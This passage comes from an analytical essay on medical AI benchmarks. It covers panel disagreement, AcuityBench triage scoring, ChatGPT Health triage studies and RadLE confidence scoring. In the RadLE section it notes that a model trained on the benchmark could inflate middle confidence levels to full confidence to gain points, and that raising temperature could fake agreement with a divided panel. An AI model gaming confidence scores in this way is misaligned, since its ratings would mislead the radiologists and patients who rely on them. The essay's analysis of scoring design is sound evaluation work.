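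Defenders of the format can point out that scores usually rise with training, as they did in radiation oncology. If the panel's votes were mostly noise, specialists would have little advantage over students. However, in *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, junior doctors training in general practice scored higher than senior medical students, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers note that there were few junior doctors and that only the students had anything at stake.

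Rising scores also cannot prove that the panel is right, because specialists can share a mistake, as the dermatologists did on difficult skin images. Fournier and colleagues acknowledge that close agreement with the panel is "inferred" to be the best use of the information. A later biopsy or scan could test this inference for some questions.

### Does disagreement measure clinical doubt?

A benchmark that treats a panel's split as the right amount of doubt assumes that specialists disagree because the medicine is uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas tested a version of that assumption in HealthBench, where physicians split on 22.5% of the cases they graded. The data comprise 60,896 individual grades from 186 physicians. (Other researchers have since reused HealthBench cases to test advice on urgency.)

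The analysis uses an odds ratio to compare disagreement in conversations labelled as having missing information or unclear wording (28.0%) with disagreement in those labelled as having no uncertainty (13.2%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the odds of disagreement were 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, in the first group and 0.132/0.868, or 0.15, in the second. The odds ratio, calculated before rounding, is 2.55.

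For genuine medical ambiguity alone, the odds ratio was 1.01, where 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval was 0.82 to 1.25, which allows for a modest effect in either direction but not one close to that of missing information. A separate set of labels supports the finding about missing information, as physicians disagreed 35.3% of the time when a conversation lacked enough context and 25.8% when it had enough.

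If the same held for script concordance panels, a split would mostly reflect reducible uncertainty in the written case. That is plausible because the cases are short. The question about oestrogen cream omits the dose and how long the woman has used it, and two neurologists who assumed different details could reasonably choose different answers. A model that matched their split would have learned how doctors respond to a brief description, which may differ from how doubtful they would be when seeing the patient.

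This inference is limited because the HealthBench physicians were grading a chatbot's replies, not diagnosing patients. Two surgeons might agree that a reply about low-grade carcinoma in situ should mention that experts differ over surgery, and both would mark that criterion as met. They might still give opposite answers if asked whether to operate. Genuine medical ambiguity could therefore divide a script concordance panel even though it had no detectable effect on the graders.

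Some disagreement was also hard to detect, because most replies had only two graders and each could answer only "met" or "not met". If 70% of all physicians would say "met" and 30% "not met", two physicians chosen at random would agree 58% of the time. If physicians were evenly split, two would still agree half the time.

### How much remains unexplained

Most of the variation in physicians' HealthBench grades is unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between lenient and strict physicians accounted for 2.4% of it and differences between the 34 criteria for 15.8%, which left 81.8% tied to neither. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. A statistical model based on features such as the length of the reply could barely predict which cases they would disagree on (AUC 0.58).

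Physicians mostly agreed about replies that were clearly good or bad, and disagreed more often about those of middling quality. The measure itself produces part of this pattern, because quality was the share of physicians who marked a criterion as met, and a share near half requires some disagreement. Correcting for this made the effect smaller but did not eliminate it.

Some of the unexplained variation in HealthBench may come from physicians who would not give the same answer twice. HealthBench can't be used to test this because no physician graded the same case again. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists reread breast biopsies they had diagnosed before and repeated an initial diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. On that basis, Borgohain and Mariathas speculate that such inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the unexplained variation.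 If script concordance panels are similar, part of every split is chance, and a model should not be rewarded for reproducing that part.

To separate these causes, designers could ask some panel members the same questions again a few weeks later, which would show how much of a split is inconsistency. They could also add a missing fact to a disputed case and ask the panel to vote again. If a 5–3–2 split became 9–1 once the doctors knew how long the woman had used the cream, the original doubt was reducible, and the best response to the first version was to ask for that fact, which the five-point scale doesn't allow.

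## Urgency of care: separate scores for agreed and disputed cases

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom often want to know how soon they need a doctor. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this question, and it keeps the disputed cases but scores them separately. It measures accuracy on cases where emergency physicians broadly agreed, and on the rest it compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of the physicians' answers. A script concordance test, by contrast, gives credit for one answer at a time.

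AcuityBench has 914 cases from five public collections: HealthBench conversations, Reddit posts asking for medical advice, synthetic messages to a clinic, and two sets of short written vignettes. Each case needs one of four answers.

| Level | Advice |
|---|---|
| A | Stay at home and watch the symptoms |
| B | Book a routine appointment in the next few weeks |
| C | Be seen by a doctor in the next 24 to 48 hours |
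| D | Leave for an emergency department immediately |

### How a case becomes ambiguous

The researchers reused existing labels for 247 cases. Twenty emergency physicians labelled the other 667, with five of them judging each case independently. A physician who found two neighbouring levels equally reasonable could choose a label between them, such as C|D.

The researchers measure disagreement by counting A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and squaring the difference between two physicians' ratings. For example, C and D give a score of 1, while B and D give 4. A label such as C|D counts as whichever of its two levels is closer to the other physician's rating. The researchers classify a case as ambiguous if the average score over all pairs of physicians is above 0.75.

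| Five ratings | Total for the ten pairs | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, C, C, D | 4 | 0.4 | Consensus |
| C, C, C, D, D | 6 | 0.6 | Consensus |
| B, C, C, C, D | 10 | 1.0 | Ambiguous |
| B, D, D, D, D | 16 | 1.6 | Ambiguous |

In the second row, three physicians would let the patient wait a day or two, and two others would send them to hospital immediately. AcuityBench counts this as agreement on C and marks a model wrong for answering D. In the last row, one outlying vote makes the case ambiguous, even if the physician who cast it misread the case.

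The rule counts a case as ambiguous only when physicians disagree widely, because a case can exceed 0.75 only if at least two physicians are two or more levels apart. This makes some sense because advice that is two levels too low is more dangerous than advice that is one level too low. But an even split between C and D never counts as ambiguous, even though that choice decides whether someone goes to hospital that night.

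Probably only a minority of the consensus cases had close votes. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.863 for the consensus cases that the panel rated and 0.041 for the ambiguous ones.

### What an accuracy score would leave out

The panel labelled 667 cases, of which 217 (33%) were ambiguous. Another 170 cases in the benchmark have an agreed label between two levels. That leaves 527 of the 914 cases (58%) with a single right answer, so a benchmark that measured only accuracy would leave out the other 387.

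| Source | Cases | Single level | Between two levels | Ambiguous | Ambiguous share of cases the panel rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench conversations | 369 | 250 | 58 | 61 | 27% of 230 |
| Reddit posts | 362 | 180 | 49 | 133 | 37% of 362 |
| Vignettes from a ChatGPT Health study | 78 | 44 | 34 | 0 | None rated |
| Synthetic clinic messages | 60 | 19 | 23 | 18 | 30% of 60 |
| Semigran symptom-checker vignettes | 45 | 34 | 6 | 5 | 33% of 15 |

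Ambiguous cases made up 37% of real patients' Reddit posts (133 of 362) and 11% of the Semigran vignettes (5 of 45). Much of the apparent difference exists because the panel rated only 15 of the vignettes, while the other 30 kept their original labels as emergencies or self-care cases. Five of those 15 (33%) were ambiguous, which is close to the rate for Reddit posts. Fifteen cases are too few for a firm comparison, though, and they were the vignettes of medium urgency, which may be harder.

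Before the panel began, AcuityBench also removed about 68 ambiguous HealthBench conversations because they contained too little information. In one, the user said only that an infant had been crying for two hours. The researchers dropped eight more after most of the physicians voted to remove them. Conversations like the one about the infant are good examples of reducible uncertainty, since the best reply would be to ask the parent about the baby. Missing information also divided HealthBench's graders, so the deleted conversations may be among the most useful for testing whether a model shows appropriate doubt.

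### Accuracy on the clear cases

The researchers tested 12 models in April 2026, using two formats. In one, the model chose a letter. In the other, it replied as it would to a patient, and GPT-4.1 classified the urgency level the reply conveyed. Each model answered every case five times, and the researchers scored its most common answer. The table shows results for five of the models on the 527 clear cases.

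| Model | Letter: correct | Letter: not urgent enough | Conversation: correct | Conversation: not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 4.2% | 78.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 35.7% |

When choosing a letter, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest and Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest, at 53.3%. About half of the clear cases are emergencies, so a program that always answered D (emergency) would score 49.7%, only 3.6 percentage points below Llama.

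All 12 models gave advice that was too mild more often in conversation than in the other format. When a model's answers in the two formats differed in urgency, the conversational answer was the less urgent one 91% of the time. In emergencies, replies often began by suggesting a call to the doctor or a visit to urgent care, and only later listed reasons to go to the emergency department. This pattern also made the models more accurate on mild cases.

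The judge's labels are uncertain. The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with one human rater on 75% of the replies checked and with the other on 84%, while the two humans agreed with each other on 73%. GPT-4.1 did not consistently choose lower levels than the humans did, so bias in the judge probably does not explain the shift.

For the 170 cases between two levels, the researchers accepted either level. The models' answers fell within the accepted pair 74% to 91% of the time. Among these accepted answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more urgent level 75% of the time and GPT-5-mini 37%. These figures measure each model's caution but not its doubt, because an answer of C to a C|D case doesn't show whether the model also treated D as reasonable.

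### Comparing a model with a divided panel

For the 217 ambiguous cases, Linzmayer and colleagues compared the distribution of the panel's votes with the distribution of the model's five answers. A physician's vote for C|D counted as half a vote for level C and half a vote for level D.

They used two measures of distance. Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the levels as unordered categories. If P is the model's distribution, Q is the panel's and M is the average of the two, then

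JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M).

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they have no level in common.

Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the levels. It is the average number of levels the model's answers would have to move to match the panel's, and it ranges from 0 to 3.

Suppose five physicians answer B, C, D, D and D.

| Model's five answers | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
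|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, D, D | 0 | 0 |
| D, D, D, D, D | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| C, C, C, C, C | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| B, B, B, B, B | 0.42 | 1.4 |

For the model that always answers D to match the panel, one of its five answers would have to move by two levels and another by one. That is three levels across five answers, a Wasserstein distance of 0.6. The models that always answer C and always answer B have the same Jensen–Shannon divergence because one physician chose each of those answers. The model that always answers B has the larger Wasserstein distance because B is further from the three Ds.

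Across the 12 models, Jensen–Shannon divergence ranged from 0.245 to 0.327 and Wasserstein distance from 0.816 to 0.957. The models ranked differently on the two measures. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fourth-lowest divergence but the highest Wasserstein distance. Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both measures, although it was only 58% accurate when choosing letters for the clear cases. If a weak model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, they can resemble those of a divided panel without reflecting the reasons the physicians disagreed.

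### How far from the panel a perfect model would be

The researchers conclude that no model closely matches the physicians. But a panel of five gives only a rough estimate of what physicians in general think. If 60% of all emergency physicians would choose D, the share choosing D in a random panel of five has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or 22 percentage points. The chance that exactly three of the five would choose D is only 35%. The model's five answers add more sampling error.

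To estimate roughly how large the problem is, suppose that 20% of all physicians would choose A, 20% B, 40% C and 20% D, and that a perfect model gives each answer with those probabilities. The table compares the model's average distance from a panel of five physicians with that of a program that always answers C.

| | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model, five answers | 0.19 | 0.62 |
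| Program that always answers C | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| The 12 models tested | 0.245–0.327 | 0.816–0.957 |

On these assumptions, even a perfect model's distance would be about 60% to 80% of that measured for the real models. The scale is also very narrow, with perfect doubt and complete certainty only 0.11 apart on one measure and 0.18 on the other. The real figures depend on how physicians would divide on each of the 217 cases, which nobody knows. Selection also affects them, since some cases are in the ambiguous set only because five physicians happened to disagree more than usual.

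Linzmayer and colleagues acknowledge that taking only five answers from each model affects the distances, but their appendix gives no human baseline for either measure. They could estimate one from their existing ratings by measuring, for each case, the distance between one physician's rating and the other four, then between one model answer and the same four. If the model answers were no further away than the physicians' ratings, most of the reported mismatch would be noise.

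There is stronger evidence that the models vary too little. The researchers pooled 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 91% of the ambiguous cases, more than half of the answers gave the same level. With the probabilities in the example, 15 answers from a perfect model would agree this much only about 23% of the time. The pooled answers were on average about a third of a level more urgent than the physicians', so part of the Wasserstein distance reflects excess caution instead of misplaced certainty.

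### Varied answers are not expressed doubt

A model could score perfectly on these distances without telling patients when it is unsure. Suppose it answers C in three of five attempts and D in the other two, the same split as the panel. Each patient would still receive one firm answer, and whether that answer sent them to hospital would depend on chance.

Suppose another model tells every patient that C is most likely right but that D is a serious possibility. This is much better advice, but if the benchmark records only the C, the model looks completely certain because its recorded answers never vary.

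The test also gave the models fewer ways to express doubt than the physicians had. Physicians could choose labels between levels, but the models had to pick one of four letters. A developer could also bring a model closer to the panel by raising its temperature, a setting that makes its answers more random. Asking the models for a probability for each level would avoid these problems and let researchers measure calibration.

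### Replacing a physician with a model

In another test, the researchers replaced one physician's rating at a time with the model's most common answer. This changed the panel's median rating in 32% to 39% of replacements, depending on the model. With the probabilities used above, substituting a different physician would change the median about 24% of the time, and the real figure is probably higher because physicians also used the labels between levels. The models may therefore change the median only slightly more often than another physician would.

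The researchers also measured how each replacement affected agreement within the panel, and treated a larger increase as better. GPT-5-mini raised alpha by 0.096, from 0.041, and Llama 3.3 70B raised it by 0.001. This increase is a poor measure of appropriate doubt, because a model that always chose the middle of the panel's range would also raise agreement, however certain it was. A new physician might raise it too, because these cases were classed as ambiguous for having unusually scattered votes.

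### Explaining why the physicians disagreed

In a more promising test, GPT-5.4 received each ambiguous case with the physicians' ratings, described the question that divided them and chose a level. An emergency physician from outside the panel then reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases, without being told that the descriptions came from an AI model.

The reviewer gave GPT-5.4's descriptions of the uncertainty an average of 4.75 out of 5, with none below 4. But the reviewer agreed with the model's urgency level in only 10 of the 20 cases, and with the panel's median in six. In one case, a person had pupils of different sizes after a head injury. The reviewer and GPT-5.4 both identified the key question as whether the difference was new, but the reviewer would have sent the patient to the emergency department, while GPT-5.4 recommended monitoring at home.

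This is close to what a patient needs, because a model that can identify the deciding question can ask it. The evidence is still limited, since one person reviewed 20 cases, all chosen because GPT-5.4 had changed its answer after seeing the ratings. The ratings also showed the model that experts disagreed and which levels they were choosing between. A chatbot talking to a patient would have to notice the uncertainty without that help.

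The researchers checked whether GPT-5.4 was just following the physicians' ratings. They took 40 cases on which all five physicians had agreed and showed the model invented ratings that disagreed. It kept the correct urgency level in 18 of the 20 cases suitable for home monitoring, but in only 14 of the 20 emergencies. The model therefore based its answers mainly on the cases, though the false disagreement sometimes led it to give less urgent advice.

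### ChatGPT Health and cases with two accepted answers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 vignettes in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), using the four urgency levels that AcuityBench later adopted. They wrote 16 versions of each vignette, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, and produced 960 answers in total.

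In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, three physicians assigned a single urgency level to 30 vignettes and two neighbouring levels to the other 30. For the second group, either level counted as correct. The supplement gives the results for each group.

| Accepted answer | Vignettes | ChatGPT Health's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 35% |
| B | 8 | 93% |
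| C | 10 | 77% |
| D | 4 | 48% |
| A or B | 2 | 100% |
| B or C | 4 | 75% |
| C or D | 24 | 99.5% |

ChatGPT Health was right 66% of the time on clear vignettes and about 96% of the time on those with two accepted levels. Accepting both levels is fair to the model, but here it made the test very easy to pass. C is an accepted answer for 28 of the 30 vignettes with two levels, so a program that always answered C would score 93% on them, compared with 33% on the clear ones.

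Reporting exact and acceptable answers separately shows how much this leniency raises scores. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, reported both for three chatbots. ChatGPT-5.5 gave the exact urgency level in 77.3% of its answers and an acceptable one in 88.7%. Grok 4.1 gave the exact level in 63.3% and an acceptable one in 75.3%.

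When the patient in a vignette with two accepted levels passed on a misleading opinion, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious, the share of changed recommendations rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of the changed answers were still within the accepted pair, so they barely affected the accuracy score. On the clear vignettes, such remarks had no significant effect on how often the advice was too mild. The researchers found this weakness because they kept the ambiguous vignettes and measured changes in the answers as well as accuracy.

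ChatGPT Health's confidence ratings were also little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, they averaged 79.3% for right answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Among answers to the same vignette, confidence did not predict which were right. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found a similar problem in mental health cases. There, 95.6% of confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots rated as less urgent.

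### The disputed emergency result

The study is best known for finding that ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 answers to four vignettes about only two patients, one with severe asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Of the 33 errors, 28 were in the asthma cases. In a supplementary test, the service recommended the emergency department for every patient with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or a torn aorta. The 52% is therefore evidence of a serious problem with particular emergencies, but it does not measure the error rate for emergencies in general.

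OpenAI told Pulse, a publication for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replied in more detail in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The original prompt required a single-letter answer and told the model to choose one even if it would normally ask a question. The researchers gave the same 60 vignettes to six general-purpose models in several formats, but could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

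| Format | Accepted answers, all vignettes | Advice too mild, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, free reply | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The emergency results looked much worse with free replies, but every free reply that counted as too mild had recommended care on the same day. The scale has no level between D (care now) and C (care within 24 to 48 hours), so the AI judges marked these replies as C. AcuityBench uses the same levels, which may also explain some of the milder advice it found in conversation.

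In 60% of the free replies, the advice to seek more urgent care also depended on something the patient was asked to check or report. For a person with asthma, the right advice may well depend on whether they can still speak in full sentences. A benchmark that allows only one message and one reply cannot test whether the model would respond properly to the patient's answer.

The effect of the format varied. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered answer and in all 25 when it could reply freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A single format is therefore a weak basis for judging a model's safety.

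Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found signs of disagreement with the answer key. A physician reviewed 15 free replies that had been difficult to classify, and the urgency level they considered appropriate was within the key's accepted range for only six. Because these replies were chosen for their difficulty, the rate of disagreement across all 60 vignettes is probably much lower. But the three physicians who wrote the key had worked from the same guidelines and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.90. AcuityBench adopted their labels without showing the vignettes to its own panel, so none of the 78 appears in its ambiguous set.

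## Radiology's Last Exam: scoring confidence and "I don't know"

The urgency tests did not reward models for stating their confidence honestly. The first version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a benchmark of difficult scans from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, did not let models express doubt. The second version, released in July 2026, scores their confidence and accepts "I don't know" as an answer.

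### The first version: one diagnosis per image

For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected scans from radiologists at several institutions, and two experienced radiologists chose 50. Each case had to be difficult but have "a single, unambiguous reference diagnosis" that a reader could reach from the image alone. The researchers excluded cases that had many plausible diagnoses or needed a second type of scan. They keep the images private so that developers cannot train models on them.

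The prompt required the single most specific diagnosis and banned "uncertainty statements". An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point. Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees read the same images.

| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
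| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The ban on expressing uncertainty hid useful information. In a case of appendicitis, GPT-5's reasoning moved between two kinds of intussusception (a section of bowel sliding into the next) and Crohn's disease before it settled on one of them. The benchmark recorded only a wrong diagnosis, as it would have if the model had been certain from the start.

That example comes from a follow-up two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), which tested Google's new model on the same 50 images. The model scored 51% in one attempt through a web interface and averaged 57% over three attempts through Google's programming interface.

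It is less clear than the title suggests that Gemini passed the trainees. The original paper puts the trainees' accuracy at 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. If those figures are right, their overall average can't be 45%, and weighting them by the number of images gives 56%. The models' figures by type of scan do match their overall scores. If 56% is correct, Gemini was behind the trainees in the web test and about level with them in the other.

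### The second version: points for confidence

RadLE 2.0 tested 16 models on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each model rated its confidence in every answer from 0 to 4. A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong. "I don't know" scores zero.

If the readers in the first version had answered every case with full confidence under the new rule, the radiologists would have gained 83 points and lost 17 for every 100 cases, for a total of 66. The trainees would have scored −10 and GPT-5 −40. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored zero, which is higher than both the trainees and GPT-5.

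In the new version, the human experts scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model scored 758. Different models led on each of the three measures.

| Measure | What it combines | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted index | Right and wrong answers, with the confidence stated for each | Claude Fable 5 |
| Accuracy index | Right answers only | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Handover readiness index | Reliability of the model's own answers, coverage, and referral of uncertain cases | Muse Spark 1.1 |

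Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the human experts, but no model scored more than 758 points, which put Gemini at least 230 points behind them. One percentage point of accuracy is two cases, and getting both confidently right instead of confidently wrong adds 40 points. Unless the experts' lead in accuracy was almost six percentage points, some of the gap must come from differences in how they and Gemini used confidence and "I don't know".

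Radiology's Last Exam also found that several models would have scored much better if they had answered fewer cases. When a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, withholding a group of answers raises the score only if more than half of them are wrong. These models therefore gave many answers that were more likely wrong than right. The problem was worst among open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) and models built for medicine, which attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

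### Why equal gains and losses reward exaggeration

A confidence scale is most informative when a model earns the most by reporting what it believes. If a level of confidence gains s points for a right answer and loses s for a wrong one, and the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

ps − (1 − p)s = s(2p − 1).

This is positive when p is above 50%, and it grows with s. A model should therefore claim the highest confidence available if it is 60% sure, and none if it is 40% sure.

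The maximum of 2,000 points over 200 cases implies that a right answer at level 4 earns ten points. The Decoder does not list the points for levels 1 to 3, so the next table uses assumed values that rise in equal steps of 2.5, with wrong answers losing as many points as right answers earn.

| Chance of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
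| 60% | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| 80% | +1.5 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +6.0 |

On these assumptions, levels 1 to 3 are never the best choice, whatever the step size s. The rule is therefore not a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, instead favors stating the model's actual confidence. If a model is 60% sure, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

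To fix a five-level scale, a designer can make the losses grow faster than the gains.

| Confidence level | If right | If wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, or "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | below 20% |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | 20% to 40% |
| 2 | +7 | −3 | 40% to 60% |
| 3 | +9 | −6 | 60% to 80% |
| 4 | +10 | −10 | above 80% |

Moving from level 3 to level 4 gains one more point if the answer is right and loses four more if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only if the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. At 70%, the expected score is 4.5 points at level 3 and 4.0 at level 4. The thresholds between the other levels are calculated the same way.

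Like the scale The Decoder describes, this repaired scale adds or subtracts ten points at full confidence and gives none for "I don't know". Whether RadLE 2.0 rewards honesty therefore depends on the points for the middle levels. If a correct answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at those levels too, the scoring rewards overstating confidence.

Even then, the July results could reflect the models' real confidence, because a model that has not learned the rule is unlikely to exploit it. The risk is greater once developers train models to score well on the benchmark. A model could then gain points by replacing every 2 and 3 with a 4, which would make its confidence ratings less useful to a radiologist.

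### How much an error should cost

The size of the penalty also determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models guess partly because most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

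They propose choosing the confidence threshold first and deriving the penalty from it. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and "I don't know" scores zero. As in the calculation for the Spanish residency exam, answering raises the expected score only when p, the probability of being right, is above c / (1 + c).

To make this threshold equal to a chosen level t, set c / (1 + c) = t and solve for c:

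c = t / (1 − t).

For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points by answering. At 90% it expects exactly zero, and at 80% it expects to lose a point. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 sets the threshold at 67%.)

At full confidence, RadLE 2.0 deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. This corresponds to a threshold of 50%, which is low for a system that diagnoses patients without supervision. As an example, suppose two models read the same 200 scans and give every answer with full confidence.

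| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 126 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 54 |
| "I don't know" | 120 | 20 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 72 | 72 |
| Score if an error costs 9 points | 40 | −360 |

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the models tie, although one makes more than 13 times as many errors as the other. With a 90% threshold, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, the cautious model is far ahead. Under that penalty, radiologists who answered everything and were right 83% of the time would average 0.83 − 0.17 × 9, or −0.7 points per case, so they would need to withhold the diagnoses they were unsure of.

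No single threshold suits every use. A wrong answer matters less when a radiologist will check it, and mistaking a cancer for a cyst is worse than confusing two harmless cysts. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors alike, but they consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm, which depends on the question, the application and the user.

Instead, they would state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions. If a benchmark penalises errors without saying how heavily, a model tuned for a 50% threshold will lose to a more cautious one on a test scored for 90%, even if both know the same amount. Once the threshold is in the prompt, the same model can adapt to different thresholds. Researchers can then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model answers fewer questions and makes fewer errors as the threshold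 rises.

The five-level scale with growing losses does much the same thing in one question. Moving up to level 1 gains four points if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong, which is the penalty ratio for a 20% threshold. The later steps have the ratios for 40%, 60% and 80%. The scale therefore shows roughly how sure a model was, while a single threshold shows only whether it was sure enough to answer.

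### Readiness to hand over a case

RadLE 2.0's handover readiness index addresses the question of which cases a hospital can let a model read alone. According to The Decoder, the index combines the reliability of the model's own answers, the share of cases the model handles itself, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist.

The two hypothetical models show why all three matter. Suppose each would have been right on 126 of the 200 scans if forced to answer them all. Then the cautious model handed over 70 cases it would have got wrong and 50 it would have got right, while the bold model handed over 20, all of which it would have got wrong.

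| Component | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the cases it answered | 95% | 70% |
| Coverage | 40% | 90% |
| Share of its potential errors that it handed over | 95% | 27% |

A simple average puts the cautious model ahead, 77 to 62. If coverage counts for half the index and the other two components for a quarter each, the bold model leads by 69 to 67. A hospital with few radiologists might prefer those weights, but the bold model would give 54 of its 200 patients a wrong diagnosis without flagging it. Publishing the three components beside the index would let each hospital choose its own weights.

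The last component is also difficult to measure when a model answers only "I don't know", because nobody can tell whether its diagnosis would have been right. A low-confidence diagnosis provides that information. Researchers could ask for a best guess even when the model hands over a case, and leave the guess out of the score.

Handing a case to a specialist helps only if the specialist does better. The Israeli journalist גואטה (2026) reports in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* on a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam hospital of how professionals read X-rays. On difficult images they were right only about 37% of the time, but their confidence stayed at around 80%. Under a 75% threshold, a reader that confident would answer and lose about 1.5 points per case on average. A penalty encourages people and models to act on their confidence, but it cannot make that confidence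 accurate.

Some cases that are hard for a model are also hard for specialists. Neural networks and dermatologists, for example, misread some of the same skin images. A handover index would be more useful if it also recorded how often the radiologists got the referred cases right.

### How newer models handle not knowing

RadLE 2.0 tested models that were current in July 2026, and several have since been replaced. AA-Omniscience, a general knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, gives some indication of how their successors behave. Models may decline to answer its questions. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

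*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. At those rates, it would answer 54 of 100 questions correctly and about 40 wrongly, and decline only six. That fits its radiology results on RadLE 2.0, where it was the most accurate model but did not score the most points.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Sol's Pro version was the one tested on RadLE 2.0. Astra's accuracy was four points higher than Sol's, so its lower rate did not come from declining questions that Sol could answer. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new set, so later results are not directly comparable with these.

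A model with a low rate is not necessarily useful. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer almost every question. Like RadLE 2.0, AA-Omniscience therefore has an overall score that also rewards right answers, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores zero.

These results are only a rough guide to radiology. Muse Spark 1.1 led RadLE's handover index after Meta had nearly halved its hallucination rate by making it decline more often, which suggests a connection. But GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was among the top models on RadLE points, even though the standard version had guessed on 92% of the general questions it failed. Higher accuracy on the general questions does not always mean higher accuracy on scans either. Claude Fable 5 answered 65% of the general questions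 correctly, 11 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, yet Gemini was more accurate on the scans. Only a new run of RadLE could establish whether GPT-6 Astra is also more cautious than its predecessor about scans.

### Hard cases and ambiguous cases

The first version of RadLE used hard cases, which few people can diagnose, but its selection rules meant that a sufficiently skilled reader could be certain of every diagnosis. If GPT-5 was unsure, that was because of its own limits rather than the image's. Such cases test whether a model expresses doubt when it can't make the diagnosis, which matters because patients already upload their scans to chatbots.

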